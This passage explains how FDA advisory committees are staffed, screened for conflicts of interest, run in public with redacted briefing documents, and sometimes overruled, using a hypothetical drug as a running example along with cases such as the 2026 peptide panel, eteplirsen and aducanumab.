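The FDA says a committee usually has nine standing members, including the chair. Members serve overlapping terms of up to four years, and most committees meet one to four times a year. The FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Advisory Committee Membership* explains that anyone may nominate themselves or someone else. Most members receive a salary for each day of meetings, plus travel costs.

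The FDA commissioner must publicly invite nominations for voting members every year. The secretary of health and human services, whose department includes the FDA, appoints the members or delegates the job to the commissioner. Under the agency's rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, voting members of a technical committee must be experts in its subject and come from varied professional backgrounds. The commissioner can remove a member for good cause, such as missing too many meetings or showing a bias that prevents objective advice.

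The FDA can also add temporary members for a single meeting. For example, if its diabetes advisers had to judge whether lowagliflozin causes heart attacks, the agency could invite several cardiologists to join them. HBW Insight's *US FDA Looks To Assure Advisory Committees' Subject Expertise* reports that the FDA may use more temporary voting members. The drawback is that the FDA already knows which product these members will judge when it chooses them.

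| Type of member | How they get the seat | Whether they vote |
|---|---|---|
| Standing scientific member | Appointment after an open call for nominations | Yes |
| Temporary scientific member | Invitation to a particular meeting | Often |
| Consumer representative | Nomination, sometimes followed by a ballot of consumer groups | Only with relevant expertise and no disqualifying conflict |
| Patient representative | Invitation to a particular meeting | Only with relevant expertise and no disqualifying conflict |
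| Industry representative | Agreement among interested industry groups | No |

The FDA requires consumer representatives to be able to analyse scientific data and to have links to consumer or community organisations, according to its *Advisory Committee Membership Types*. They have included nurses, lawyers and professors. For consumer seats without a vote, FDA staff put three to five nominees on a ballot and consumer organisations elect one. If industry groups can't agree on a single representative within 60 days, the commissioner chooses one. Both procedures appear in LegalFix's *Nominations and selection of nonvoting members of standing technical advisory committees*, a copy of the federal rule.

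An industry representative speaks for the whole industry, not a particular company. A 1997 law required these representatives only on new drug committees, but the FDA decided to also add them to existing ones, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *FDA advisory committees*.

### What balance requires

FACA requires an advisory committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and the work it has to do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023), an agency shows that it has complied by submitting a plan when it sets up or renews a committee it was not required to create. The plan must explain where the agency will look for candidates, which officials will assess the balance, and which kinds of expertise or interests the members will represent.

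Neither the law nor the government-wide rules explain how to tell whether a committee is balanced. The National Academies point out that the rules give only general advice, such as including qualified people on technical committees. The FDA has interpreted balance as a mix of professions, sexes, ethnic groups and regions, along with consumer and industry representatives.

A lowagliflozin committee could therefore include a diabetes specialist, a statistician and a consumer advocate from different parts of the country, all of whom already thought the drug should be approved. Its members' backgrounds would be balanced, but their opinions would not. Choosing members for their opinions would also be a problem, because the FDA wants scientific members to judge the evidence with an open mind. A court has ruled on the balance of a federal vaccine committee under the balance requirement.

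### Screening an adviser for conflicts

Suppose the FDA wants advice on lowagliflozin from a diabetes specialist who owns $30,000 of Green Pharmaceuticals shares. The FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014) describes most of the process that follows.

1. The specialist becomes a special government employee, a category for people who work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365. Special government employees must give their own best judgement instead of speaking for a group.
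2. Before the meeting, the specialist files a confidential report of financial interests related to its subject. These can include shares, jobs, consulting fees, research grants, patents and payments for speaking.
3. FDA staff look for conflicts. They also consider the interests of the specialist's immediate family, employer and business partners, any organisation the specialist helps to run, and any company with which the specialist is negotiating a job. Shares in a rival drug company count too, because approving lowagliflozin could reduce its sales.
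4. If the matter before the committee could affect any of these interests, the specialist cannot take part. Exemptions cover interests that federal ethics officials consider too small or remote to matter.
5. The FDA can grant a conflict waiver, which is official permission to take part anyway. It must conclude that its need for the specialist's services outweighs the potential conflict. The waiver can let the specialist speak but not vote.
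6. The specialist must agree to let the FDA publish the conflict. At least 15 days before the meeting, the agency posts the waiver and its reasons online, giving the value of the shares as a range, in this case $25,001 to $50,000. If it learns of the conflict less than 30 days before the meeting, it can post the waiver as late as the day itself.

The public therefore sees the conflicts that the FDA has decided to allow, but the agency can withhold a company's name if publishing it would reveal confidential commercial information.

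FDA staff also check for relationships that do not legally disqualify an adviser but could make people doubt the adviser's impartiality. Daval and Kesselheim cite a 2017 study by Xu and colleagues that found that these apparent conflicts were much more common than disqualifying ones. In 2016 the FDA considered requiring advisers to disclose apparent conflicts.

The rules exempt nonvoting consumer and industry representatives from the ban on financial conflicts, but only for interests within the group they represent. The FDA reasons that it invites these people to speak for a particular interest, so sharing that interest should not disqualify them.

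### How Congress tightened and then loosened the rules

A general federal law already barred government advisers from matters that could affect their finances, unless they had a waiver. In 1997 Congress added a rule for the FDA's drug committees. An adviser who stood to gain financially, or whose family did, could vote only if the committee would otherwise lack "essential expertise".

The withdrawal of Vioxx in 2004 led to a stricter law. In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended that a substantial majority of the FDA's advisers have no significant financial involvement with companies their advice might affect. The same year, Congress extended the FDA-specific restrictions to all of the agency's committees and limited the number of waivers, but it did not adopt the institute's standard.

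The 2007 law based the limit on the share of advisers who took part with waivers that year. The FDA could grant waivers at no more than 95% of that rate in 2008, and the cap fell by five percentage points a year to 75% in 2012. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 advisers attending meetings in 2007 had waivers, at most 75 of every 1,000 could have them in 2012.

| | 1997 law | 2007 law | 2012 law |
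|---|---|---|---|
| Committees covered | Those advising on new drugs | All FDA committees | All FDA committees |
| What a conflicted adviser could not do without a waiver | Vote | Take part | Take part |
| When the FDA could grant a waiver | If the committee needed the adviser's essential expertise | If the committee needed the adviser's essential expertise | If the need for the adviser outweighs the potential conflict |
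| Limit on the number of waivers | None | A yearly cap, falling until 2012 | None |

In 2012 Congress removed the cap and the "essential expertise" test, which left the FDA with the waiver test in general federal law. Congress also wanted the agency to search harder for advisers. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA must ask at least every 180 days for universities, medical societies, patient groups and product developers to suggest candidates. It must also report to Congress every year how many of the people it contacted could not serve because of a financial conflict. The 2007 version required the FDA to report vacancies, but not how many experts the conflict rules excluded.

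The FDA granted few waivers after the law was loosened. Daval and Kesselheim report that fewer than 1% of its advisers took part under a waiver between 2012 and 2018. Since the law would have allowed more, the low figure reflects the agency's own choices, and a future commissioner could grant more waivers without a change in the law.

### Whether financial ties change votes

Peter Lurie and colleagues compared advisers' declared conflicts with their votes in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006). They studied meetings from 2001 to 2004, before the stricter law. Conflicts were common, and advisers seldom withdrew because of them. Some kinds of conflict were weakly associated with votes, but removing every adviser with a conflict would not have reversed the majority at any meeting.

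Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) examined votes on drug committees from 1997 to 2011. It found that advisers with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to support the drug than advisers without ties. The association was strongest for those who sat on that company's advisory boards. Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias in the company's favour.

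One explanation is that an adviser who works for many companies depends less on any one of them. Another is that companies hire experts who already like their products, and who may vote for them even if the money has no effect. Neither study could settle this, because financial ties were not assigned to advisers at random.

The FDA's screening also cannot detect payments that advisers have not yet received. *Hidden conflicts?* (2018), an investigation by Charles Piller in *Science*, used a federal database of industry payments to follow doctors who had advised on drugs that the FDA later approved. Many went on to receive substantial fees or research funding from the makers of those drugs or their competitors.

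These payments do not show that companies were rewarding favourable votes, because drug companies and the FDA both want to work with leading specialists and would often choose the same people. But an adviser who expects paid work from a company may have a reason to avoid offending it. The disclosure rules cover a future employer only if the adviser is already negotiating with it or has agreed to a job.

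Researchers have paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded Groups* (Millman, 2026) describes a study by Genevieve Kanter (formerly Pham-Kanter) and Toni Mankowitz of nearly 240 voting meetings of 12 committees between 2013 and 2022. In nearly 40% of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative had active ties to an advocacy group funded by drug companies. In 11%, the group had received money from the company whose product was under review.

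At 89% of meetings of the committee for nervous system drugs, a consumer representative had ties to a group funded by drug companies. Many of these ties were not public. The researchers think representatives may also have failed to report some ties to the FDA, partly because its forms do not emphasise them.

A grant to a patient group is different from a payment to the person voting, and many patient groups could not easily replace industry money. The study identified financial links but did not show that they changed any votes. Kanter still thinks the FDA should probably look at these links more closely, because some of the groups depend heavily on industry.

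### The cost of excluding experts

As with monitoring boards, the leading experts on a drug have often worked with companies in the field. Excluding them may deprive the committee of the people most likely to recognise an unusual side effect or a weakness in the trial's design, but including them may lead the public to doubt even sound advice. That doubt matters because the FDA makes the final decision itself, and part of the committee's value is to give people a reason to trust it.

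The low number of waivers shows that the FDA can run committees without many advisers who have disqualifying conflicts, but not how much expertise the committees lose. An adviser without industry ties might know the science just as well, or might have avoided the conflict by working in a different field.

The FDA can reduce the problem without going to either extreme by recruiting more widely, inviting specialists for a single meeting, or letting a conflicted expert speak without voting. That expert may still persuade the members who vote, but the public will at least know about the conflict. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that the agency should worry more about an adviser who works only for the sponsor than about one who works for several competing companies. But a committee whose advisers have many industry ties could favour the industry as a whole, for example by accepting weaker evidence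 from every company.

### The 2025 limit on industry members

In April 2025 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that the agency would restrict employees of companies it regulates from serving on its advisory committees. He said their membership suggested a "cozy relationship" between the agency and industry. The FDA allowed exceptions when a law requires an industry representative or, in rare cases, when only a company employee has the necessary expertise. Industry employees could still attend meetings and present their views.

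The change affected industry representatives, who already had no vote. Kanter told BioSpace, in *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’*, that the policy did not address the harder problem of scientific members' industry ties. She expected the FDA to remove industry representatives mainly from committees older than the 1997 law. She also thought these representatives could be useful because they can explain practical matters, such as manufacturing constraints, that a sponsor may not get a chance to raise.

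Makary promised patients and caregivers a larger role. They can describe what it is like to live with a disease and which risks they would accept for a better treatment. But Kanter noted that they generally do not go through the same screening for scientific expertise as other members. Her 2026 study also suggests that replacing industry representatives with patients would not necessarily remove industry influence.

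Makary resigned in May 2026. His temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, restored the routine use of advisory committees, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026). On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for scientific members and consumer representatives. Diamantas then resigned, effective 4 December, and the government named Sara Brenner the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026).

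### The peptide panel

A dispute in July 2026 showed how much the choice of voting members can matter. The FDA asked its Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee whether compounding pharmacies, which prepare medicines for individual patients, should be allowed to use seven peptides. Some people take these unapproved drugs for injuries, insomnia and other conditions. Orrick's *FDA Peptide Compounding Vote* (2026) reports that the agency's staff recommended against all seven.

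Before the meeting, FDA staff raised concerns about newly appointed members' commercial conflicts, according to MedEsthetics' *FDA Raises Conflict of Interest Questions on Peptide Advisory Panel* (2026). The *Washington Post* reported that at least seven members had ties to peptide-related businesses and clinics, as quoted in Schwitzer's *The perplexing promotion of peptides* (2026). Another member was the son of a congresswoman who had urged the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to convene the panel. Kennedy has called himself a "big fan" of peptides. Lurie, who now runs the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, said the committee would typically exclude people who appeared to have a financial interest in the vote.

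The committee backed six of the seven peptides (McDermott, *PCAC backs majority of peptides in two-day public meeting*, 2026). The vote on two of them, BPC-157 and KPV, was 8 to 6 with one abstention (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*), so one supporter switching sides would have produced a tie. The totals do not show how the members with connections to peptide businesses voted, but there were enough of them to decide the outcome. In Lurie's study of meetings two decades earlier, removing the advisers with conflicts would never have changed which side won.

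## Public hearings and trade secrets in FDA advisory review

At an advisory committee meeting, outside experts discuss a company's unpublished data in front of its competitors, investors and the press. This is unusual because the FDA keeps most of its work on unapproved drugs confidential. Peter Lurie explains in Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* that the public does not normally learn of an application to sell a drug until the FDA approves it, unless the company announces the application. If the FDA called a meeting on lowagliflozin, anyone could find out that Green Pharmaceuticals had applied and read the main trial results and the agency reviewers' assessment of them. The trial would usually be over by then, so publishing the comparison with placebo could no longer change how the trial's doctors and patients behaved.

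### How the FDA calls a meeting

FDA rules from 1979 list the kinds of drugs that should have priority for committee review. They include drugs that have a narrow margin between benefit and risk, pose significant safety hazards, or are the subject of major controversy. Daval and Kesselheim point out that the list does not bind the agency in practice. If a drug contains an active ingredient that the FDA has never approved, the law requires the agency either to consult a committee or to explain in its decision letter to the company why it did not.

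Under eCFR's *§ 14.22 Meetings of an advisory committee*, a committee can meet only if a designated government employee approves both the meeting and its agenda.

The FDA has consulted its advisory committees less often over time, so most new drugs reach the market without a public hearing. It sent 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee and 6% of those it approved in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. Under Commissioner Makary, the agency preferred small expert panels, RAPS reported in 2026.

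### Preparing the briefing documents

Committee members usually receive two briefing documents before a meeting. The company makes its case in one, and FDA staff give their own analysis in the other. The FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) sets out a timetable of about 11 weeks for preparing them. It works as follows if the company wants to keep some of its material secret:

| Business days before the meeting | Step |
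|---|---|
| 55 | The FDA tells the company that it plans to consult a committee, and on what |
| 42 | The company submits a complete version of its document and a redacted one |
| 34 | The FDA says whether it accepts the redactions |
| 33 to 29 | The two sides discuss any disagreement |
| 28 | The FDA gives its final decision |
| 22 | The company submits its final versions |
| 21 to 14 | The FDA sends the complete documents to the committee, and sends the company the public version of the agency's own document |
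| 13 to 9 | The company can object to anything in the FDA's document that it considers secret |
| 7 | The FDA decides on those objections |
| 2 | The FDA posts the public versions of both documents online |

A company that agrees to publish its entire document can submit it 22 business days before the meeting instead of 42. The four extra weeks to prepare give the company a practical reason to leave trade secrets out.

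A company that wants redactions has to explain each one in detail. Writing "confidential" on a page does not oblige the FDA to withhold it, according to eCFR's *§ 20.27 Submission of records marked as confidential*. If the FDA rejects a redaction, the company can accept publication, remove the passage from its document, or ask a federal court to block the release. Removing a passage may not keep its data secret, because FDA staff can still discuss them in their own document. If the company sues, the FDA withholds the disputed material and may postpone the meeting until the court decides, which could delay the company's own drug.

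The FDA also tells companies to leave promotional claims out of their documents, including speculation that goes beyond what a study found. It posts each company's document with a notice that the agency does not necessarily agree with it, and can publish a correction if anything in it is misleading.

Committee members usually receive the documents two or three weeks before a meeting, while the public may have only two business days to read them. Lurie says the public gets even this much notice because Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the agency. Two days is long enough for a journalist to find the reviewers' main criticisms, but hardly long enough for an outside statistician to check a large trial.

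### What a company can keep secret

FACA requires agencies to publish what they give their advisers, but lets them withhold anything exempt under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that gives people the right to request government records. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The eCFR includes the FDA's definitions of both.

A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used to make a product. It must result from innovation or substantial effort and relate directly to production. The method Green Pharmaceuticals uses to make lowagliflozin could qualify, but the number of heart attacks in its trial could not, because nobody uses that number to make the drug.

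Confidential commercial information is broader than trade secrets and covers the kind of valuable business information that companies customarily hold in strict confidence. Trial results can qualify while a drug is in development, but the FDA considers it appropriate to publish them for a committee meeting if they are relevant to the question under discussion. The agency reasons that the committee often needs them to judge the drug, and that companies know such meetings are public.

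Applied to lowagliflozin, the FDA's 2008 guidance would usually divide the material like this:

| Subject | Usually public | Usually blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results | Summaries and analyses of benefits and side effects, including heart attacks in each group | The complete patient-by-patient data |
| Trial methods | The protocol and the statistical analysis plan | – |
| The pill | Its general properties and proposed label | Details of the formulation that are not on the label |
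| Manufacturing | – | The production process and quality control |
| The business | Anything the company has already published | Suppliers, customers and production costs |
| Patients | Summaries, which may include individual examples | Details that would invade a patient's privacy |

A reader of the company's public document can check whether its conclusions follow from the reported results, but cannot recalculate those results from the patients' records. Committee members also see the passages blacked out in the public version, but neither they nor the company may discuss them in open session. This prevents the company from keeping information secret in its document and then using it to persuade the committee in public.

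### Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader

In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier for companies to keep information from the public. The *Argus Leader*, a newspaper in South Dakota, had asked the government for the amount each store took in food stamps, and a grocers' trade association fought the release. For decades, lower courts had treated commercial information as confidential only if releasing it was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in the future, according to Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*.

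The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test because the act's text does not mention it. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential under the new rule at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business. He objected that otherwise a business and an agency could keep information from the public whenever both wanted to.

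The FDA's guidance on briefing documents predates this ruling. It treats summaries of trial results as public unless the company shows that releasing them would probably cause "substantial competitive harm", the test the court rejected. Green Pharmaceuticals might now argue that its results are confidential simply because it has always kept them private. The FDA could reply that it has told companies for years that it will discuss such results in public, so a company could hardly claim that the agency had promised to keep them secret. It could also cite separate rules that, in its view, let it publish this material for a meeting.

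### The day of the meeting

The company usually presents its case first, then the FDA's reviewers present theirs, and committee members can question both. Since the pandemic, most meetings have taken place online, and the FDA streams them live.

The open public hearing typically lasts an hour. Anyone can ask to speak, and the FDA usually gives each speaker five to ten minutes, according to *FDA issues Guidance on Public Comment Procedures at Advisory Committee Meetings*. That leaves room for six to twelve people. The agency can turn away speakers whose topic is unrelated to the committee's work. Speakers have to sign up in advance, possibly before they have seen the briefing documents.

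The committee then discusses questions written by FDA staff, and usually votes on some of them. Members once voted in turn by raising their hands, so later voters knew the earlier votes. In 2008 the FDA introduced simultaneous voting. Members now vote electronically and usually discuss the result afterwards. Suppose the FDA asks whether lowagliflozin's benefits outweigh its risks, and the vote is 7 to 5 against. Some members may have voted no because they think the drug causes heart attacks, and others because they want a longer trial. The company could answer the second objection with more data, so the members' spoken reasons can be more useful to the FDA than the count.

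The FDA later publishes the transcript, minutes and slides. The official record also includes any committee reports and the written material the committee considered, according to the federal rule as reproduced by CustomsMobile. The record closes by the time the committee gives its advice, so neither side can add evidence afterwards to make the advice look better or worse.

### When the FDA can close a session

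The FDA commissioner can close part of an advisory committee meeting, but not all of it, to protect trade secrets, confidential commercial information, personal privacy, law enforcement files or certain internal drafts. The agency's chief lawyer must agree, the closed part must be as short as possible, and the FDA must announce the reason for closing it. FindLaw reproduces the rule that sets these limits.

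If the lowagliflozin committee were considering whether a manufacturing impurity was causing heart attacks, the company could describe its manufacturing process in a closed session. The committee would then return to open session to discuss the heart attacks, unless it could not separate the two subjects. It would normally have to work out its recommendation in public too, because forming advice is not in itself a reason for secrecy.

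The rule also limits who can attend. The industry representative has to leave while the committee discusses another company's secrets, but a consumer representative who is a special government employee may stay. If officials let in anyone not entitled to attend, they must open the session to everyone.

### What publicity achieves

Public meetings can reveal a drug's dangers before the FDA acts on them. Daval and Kesselheim cite the political scientist Susan Moffitt, who found that two committee meetings on Vioxx led to the first popular press reports linking the drug to heart problems, before Merck withdrew it. Doctors and patients who read the reports had a warning they would otherwise have lacked, although the publicity did not protect patients quickly.

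A public record also makes it harder for the FDA to ignore its advisers quietly. In 2020, no member of the advisory committee voted in favour of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. When the FDA approved it the following year, critics could compare the decision with the members' objections, and the agency published a short reply to some of those objections.

Supporters of public meetings also think they increase trust. Lurie argues that fewer people would have accepted COVID-19 vaccines if the FDA had not discussed them so openly. Daval and Kesselheim contrast the vaccines with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that the FDA authorised for COVID-19 in March 2020 without consulting a committee. Many people attributed that decision to political pressure. But the evidence for the vaccines was also far stronger, so the comparison cannot isolate the meetings' effect on trust.

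### What publicity costs

A company with billions of dollars at stake has good reason to rehearse for an advisory committee meeting, and some consultants specialise in preparing companies for them. A polished presentation may help the committee follow complicated data, but it may also give a well-funded company an advantage unrelated to its drug. The FDA's reviewers can limit this advantage by presenting their own analysis on the same day.

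The FDA screens committee members for conflicts of interest, but it only encourages speakers at the public hearing to disclose their financial ties. A company, or a patient group it funds, can help sympathetic patients attend, for example by paying for their travel, though those patients may still be telling the truth. Kanter's research on committee members suggests that financial ties to companies are common among patient groups.

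Even speakers with no financial ties are an unrepresentative sample. Patients who believe that a drug saved them have a strong reason to speak, and the hearing cannot include patients who died from taking it. Speakers' testimony can tell the committee which risks patients would accept, but it is poor evidence of whether the drug works. Committee members may also find it harder to vote against a drug in front of people who have no other treatment.

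Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has suggested that committees need not vote at every meeting, but members disagree. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former members in 2024, and 87% gave voting the highest possible rating for importance. It also cites a survey of more than 400 members by the consultancy 3D Communications, in which 95% wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of products. These figures don't measure whether voting improves the FDA's decisions.

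### Publishing rejection letters

A committee's vote against a drug is public, but until 2025 the FDA usually did not publish its own reasons for rejecting the drug. It puts these reasons in a complete response letter, which it traditionally treated as confidential commercial information. Companies could decide how much of the letter to reveal.

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it explains why in a complete response letter to the company. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the press releases that companies had issued about them. The letters gave 687 reasons for refusing approval, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, or about 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. In 2010 an FDA task force had proposed publishing the letters, but companies objected and the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, said the real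 obstacle was the number of staff the FDA would need to redact them.

Makary began publishing the letters in July 2025. The first batch contained more than 200, but all were for products the FDA later approved, and most were already public, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. In September, the agency released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, note that the public had never had access to such letters. The FDA promised to publish future letters promptly, but many of those it had released were heavily redacted, as BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* reported.

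In April 2026 the FDA stopped publishing new drug rejection letters after a law firm filed a petition for an unnamed drug company. The firm objected that companies had too little say before publication and that the FDA had failed to remove some confidential details, and it asked the agency to notify companies first, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). Companies have weeks to dispute redactions before a committee meeting, but they have little time to do so when the FDA publishes a letter soon after sending it. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own rules, as reported in RAPS's *Expert*.

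In July the FDA confirmed the pause, then posted 14 more letters a few days later, according to Fierce Biotech. It planned to propose a rule in October that would give the commissioner more discretion to release the letters, though RAPS warned that such plans often slip. On 2 October, in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), the agency again defended publishing them. By 12 November it appeared to have paused publication again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

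While it lasted, the policy seems to have made companies more careful. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* say that companies have less room to describe a rejection differently from the FDA. The law firm Debevoise warned its clients in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) that investors can also use a letter as evidence in a lawsuit if a company has misdescribed it. But redactions still leave gaps, and the minutes of companies' private meetings with the FDA remain secret.

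Other parts of the FDA are more open because Congress requires it. The agency must announce a petition to approve a new food additive within 30 days of filing it, and must have a public advisory committee review every application to market a tobacco product as less harmful, as RAPS reports. CSPI, the consumer group that Lurie runs, made 32 recommendations for greater openness at the FDA (CSPI, 2026). None definitely needs a new law, but the group thinks 16 would benefit from one. Without a law requiring publication, each new commissioner can decide whether the public sees the rejection letters.

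## How often the FDA overrules its advisers

FDA advisory committees vote in public, so researchers can count how often the agency goes against their advice. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the FDA acted in line with 88% of its drug committees' votes between 2010 and 2021. That figure covers only drugs the FDA chose to send to a committee, and by 2021 it was sending very few.

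### What counts as an override

An override is an FDA decision that goes against its advisers' recommendation. Suppose the lowagliflozin committee votes 7 to 5 against approval. If the FDA approves the drug three months later on the same evidence, it has overruled the committee. If the FDA approves it three years later because of a new trial by Green Pharmaceuticals, that is not an override, because the committee never saw the new results. An approval limited to patients with healthy hearts is harder to classify, since some of the seven who voted no might have accepted it.

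Counting hundreds of votes requires simpler rules. Daval and colleagues treated the majority's position as the committee's recommendation and left out ties. They compared it with what the FDA had done by one year after the vote and by 30 November 2022. When a committee voted on several questions, they counted a yes if it favoured approving the drug for any use.

Under these rules, researchers sometimes record a disagreement where there was none. Advisers once voted to defer a decision on using pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, for a type of breast cancer until more trial results arrived. The FDA waited for the results and then approved that use. A researcher who compares only the vote and the final outcome would record a disagreement, even though the FDA followed the advice. The FDA did overrule its advisers on two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib. Advisers had voted to wait for further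 results on both, but the FDA approved the drugs before those results came in.

### The main counts

Daval and colleagues read the minutes of 409 meetings. In 82 of them, the committee did not vote on any decision the FDA had to make. The researchers also left out ties, votes that a later meeting replaced, and some votes that did not fit the study's categories. Of the 298 votes that remained, the FDA acted in line with 262. Agreement was about the same for new drugs, new uses of existing drugs, and safety measures such as label changes.

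Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied 376 advisory committee votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA agreed with 78% of them. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found 85% agreement. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports more recent figures from the investment bank Jefferies ("adcomm" is short for advisory committee).

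| Count | Period | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues | 1997–2006 | New drug approvals | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | 376 votes | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 298 votes | 88% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017–2021 | Recommendations from 88 meetings | 85% |
| Another analysis cited by Daval and colleagues | 2017–2022 | 133 approval decisions | 86% |
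| Jefferies | 2020–2024 | Committee recommendations | 84% |
| Jefferies | 2025 | 7 recommendations | 57% |

The studies in the table used different rules, which may be why the FDA seems to follow its advisers more often over time until 2025. Zhang and colleagues looked only at what the FDA did within a year of each vote. That limit cannot explain the whole gap, because Daval and colleagues found 86% agreement on new drugs even at one year. The rest probably comes from the different years and kinds of decision in each sample, and from how the researchers turned several votes into one recommendation. Daval and colleagues found no trend in their own data, where agreement was lowest in 2014, at 73%.

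### Overruling a yes and overruling a no

The overall rate hides a difference between the two kinds of override. For new drugs, the results depend heavily on when the researchers checked:

| Committee's vote | What the FDA had done after one year | What the FDA had done by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Approved 127 of 149 (85%) | Approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
| No | Not approved 58 of 66 (88%) | Not approved 40 of 60 (67%) |
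| All votes | In line with 185 of 215 (86%) | In line with 182 of 207 (88%) |

After one year, the FDA looks slightly more cautious than its advisers. It had not yet approved 22 drugs they supported and had approved 8 they opposed. Zhang and colleagues, who also used a one-year limit, found that the FDA was usually stricter than its advisers when the two disagreed. By November 2022 the pattern had reversed, with only 5 of the supported drugs still unapproved and 20 of the opposed drugs on the market.

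Delays and new evidence explain most of this reversal. A drug with a yes vote may wait for approval because of a factory problem or an unfinished inspection, and 17 of the 22 drugs delayed after a yes vote were eventually approved. After a no vote, the company can collect more evidence. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote. The one-year figure, 8 of 66 or about one in eight, is therefore a better estimate than the overall figure of how often the FDA approves a drug on much the same evidence the committee rejected. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that the FDA agreed with 67% of no votes, but the remaining third includes drugs approved more than a year after the vote.

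The FDA rarely consults a committee again before approving a drug that the committee opposed. Daval and colleagues found eight drugs on which committees voted twice. In six cases the vote changed from no to yes, and the FDA approved all eight drugs after the second meeting. For most of the other drugs, nobody knows whether the new evidence would have persuaded the advisers. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that the agency avoids second meetings to protect its reputation. The voting data are consistent with that explanation, but also with officials thinking the new evidence was clear enough to make another meeting unnecessary.

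### Close votes

In most counts, a 7 to 6 vote has the same weight as a 13 to 0 vote. But when a committee is almost evenly divided, any decision the FDA makes will go against about half of its advisers. Volanesorsen is one of the five drugs that the FDA had not approved despite a yes vote, but eight of the twenty committee members had voted against it. Daval and colleagues excluded five tied votes, four of which were followed by approval.

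Two of the three overrides that Jefferies counted in 2025 also look milder in detail. The FDA approved Zusduri, a bladder cancer drug, after its advisers voted 5 to 4 against it. Advisers also voted against Blenrep, a multiple myeloma drug, in two drug combinations. The FDA approved it in only one of them, and for a narrower group of patients than its maker, GSK, had proposed. In the third override, the FDA rejected SI-6603, an injection for slipped discs, after its advisers voted in favour of it.

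The sample is also small, with three overrides in seven cases. If the FDA's override rate had stayed at its usual 16%, there would be three or more overrides by chance in about 9% of years with seven cases.

### Eteplirsen

In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen against the advice of both its advisory committee and its own reviewers. The drug treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Its maker, Sarepta, relied mostly on a study of 12 boys, whom it compared with patients from earlier records.

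The committee voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that this study did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. It also voted 7 to 6 against the weaker claim that the drug produced enough dystrophin, the muscle protein these patients lack, to make a benefit reasonably likely. Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre, disagreed with the second vote and approved the drug. Some of her staff objected, but the commissioner, Robert Califf, let the decision stand.

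Woodcock used accelerated approval, a procedure for serious diseases. It lets the FDA approve a drug based on its effect on an indirect measure, such as a protein level, if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is the best-known case of the FDA overruling a committee. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two identical Phase 3 trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis found they were unlikely to succeed. The full data later showed 22% less decline on the high dose than on placebo in one trial and no benefit in the other. Biogen applied for approval anyway, arguing that the successful trial was more reliable.

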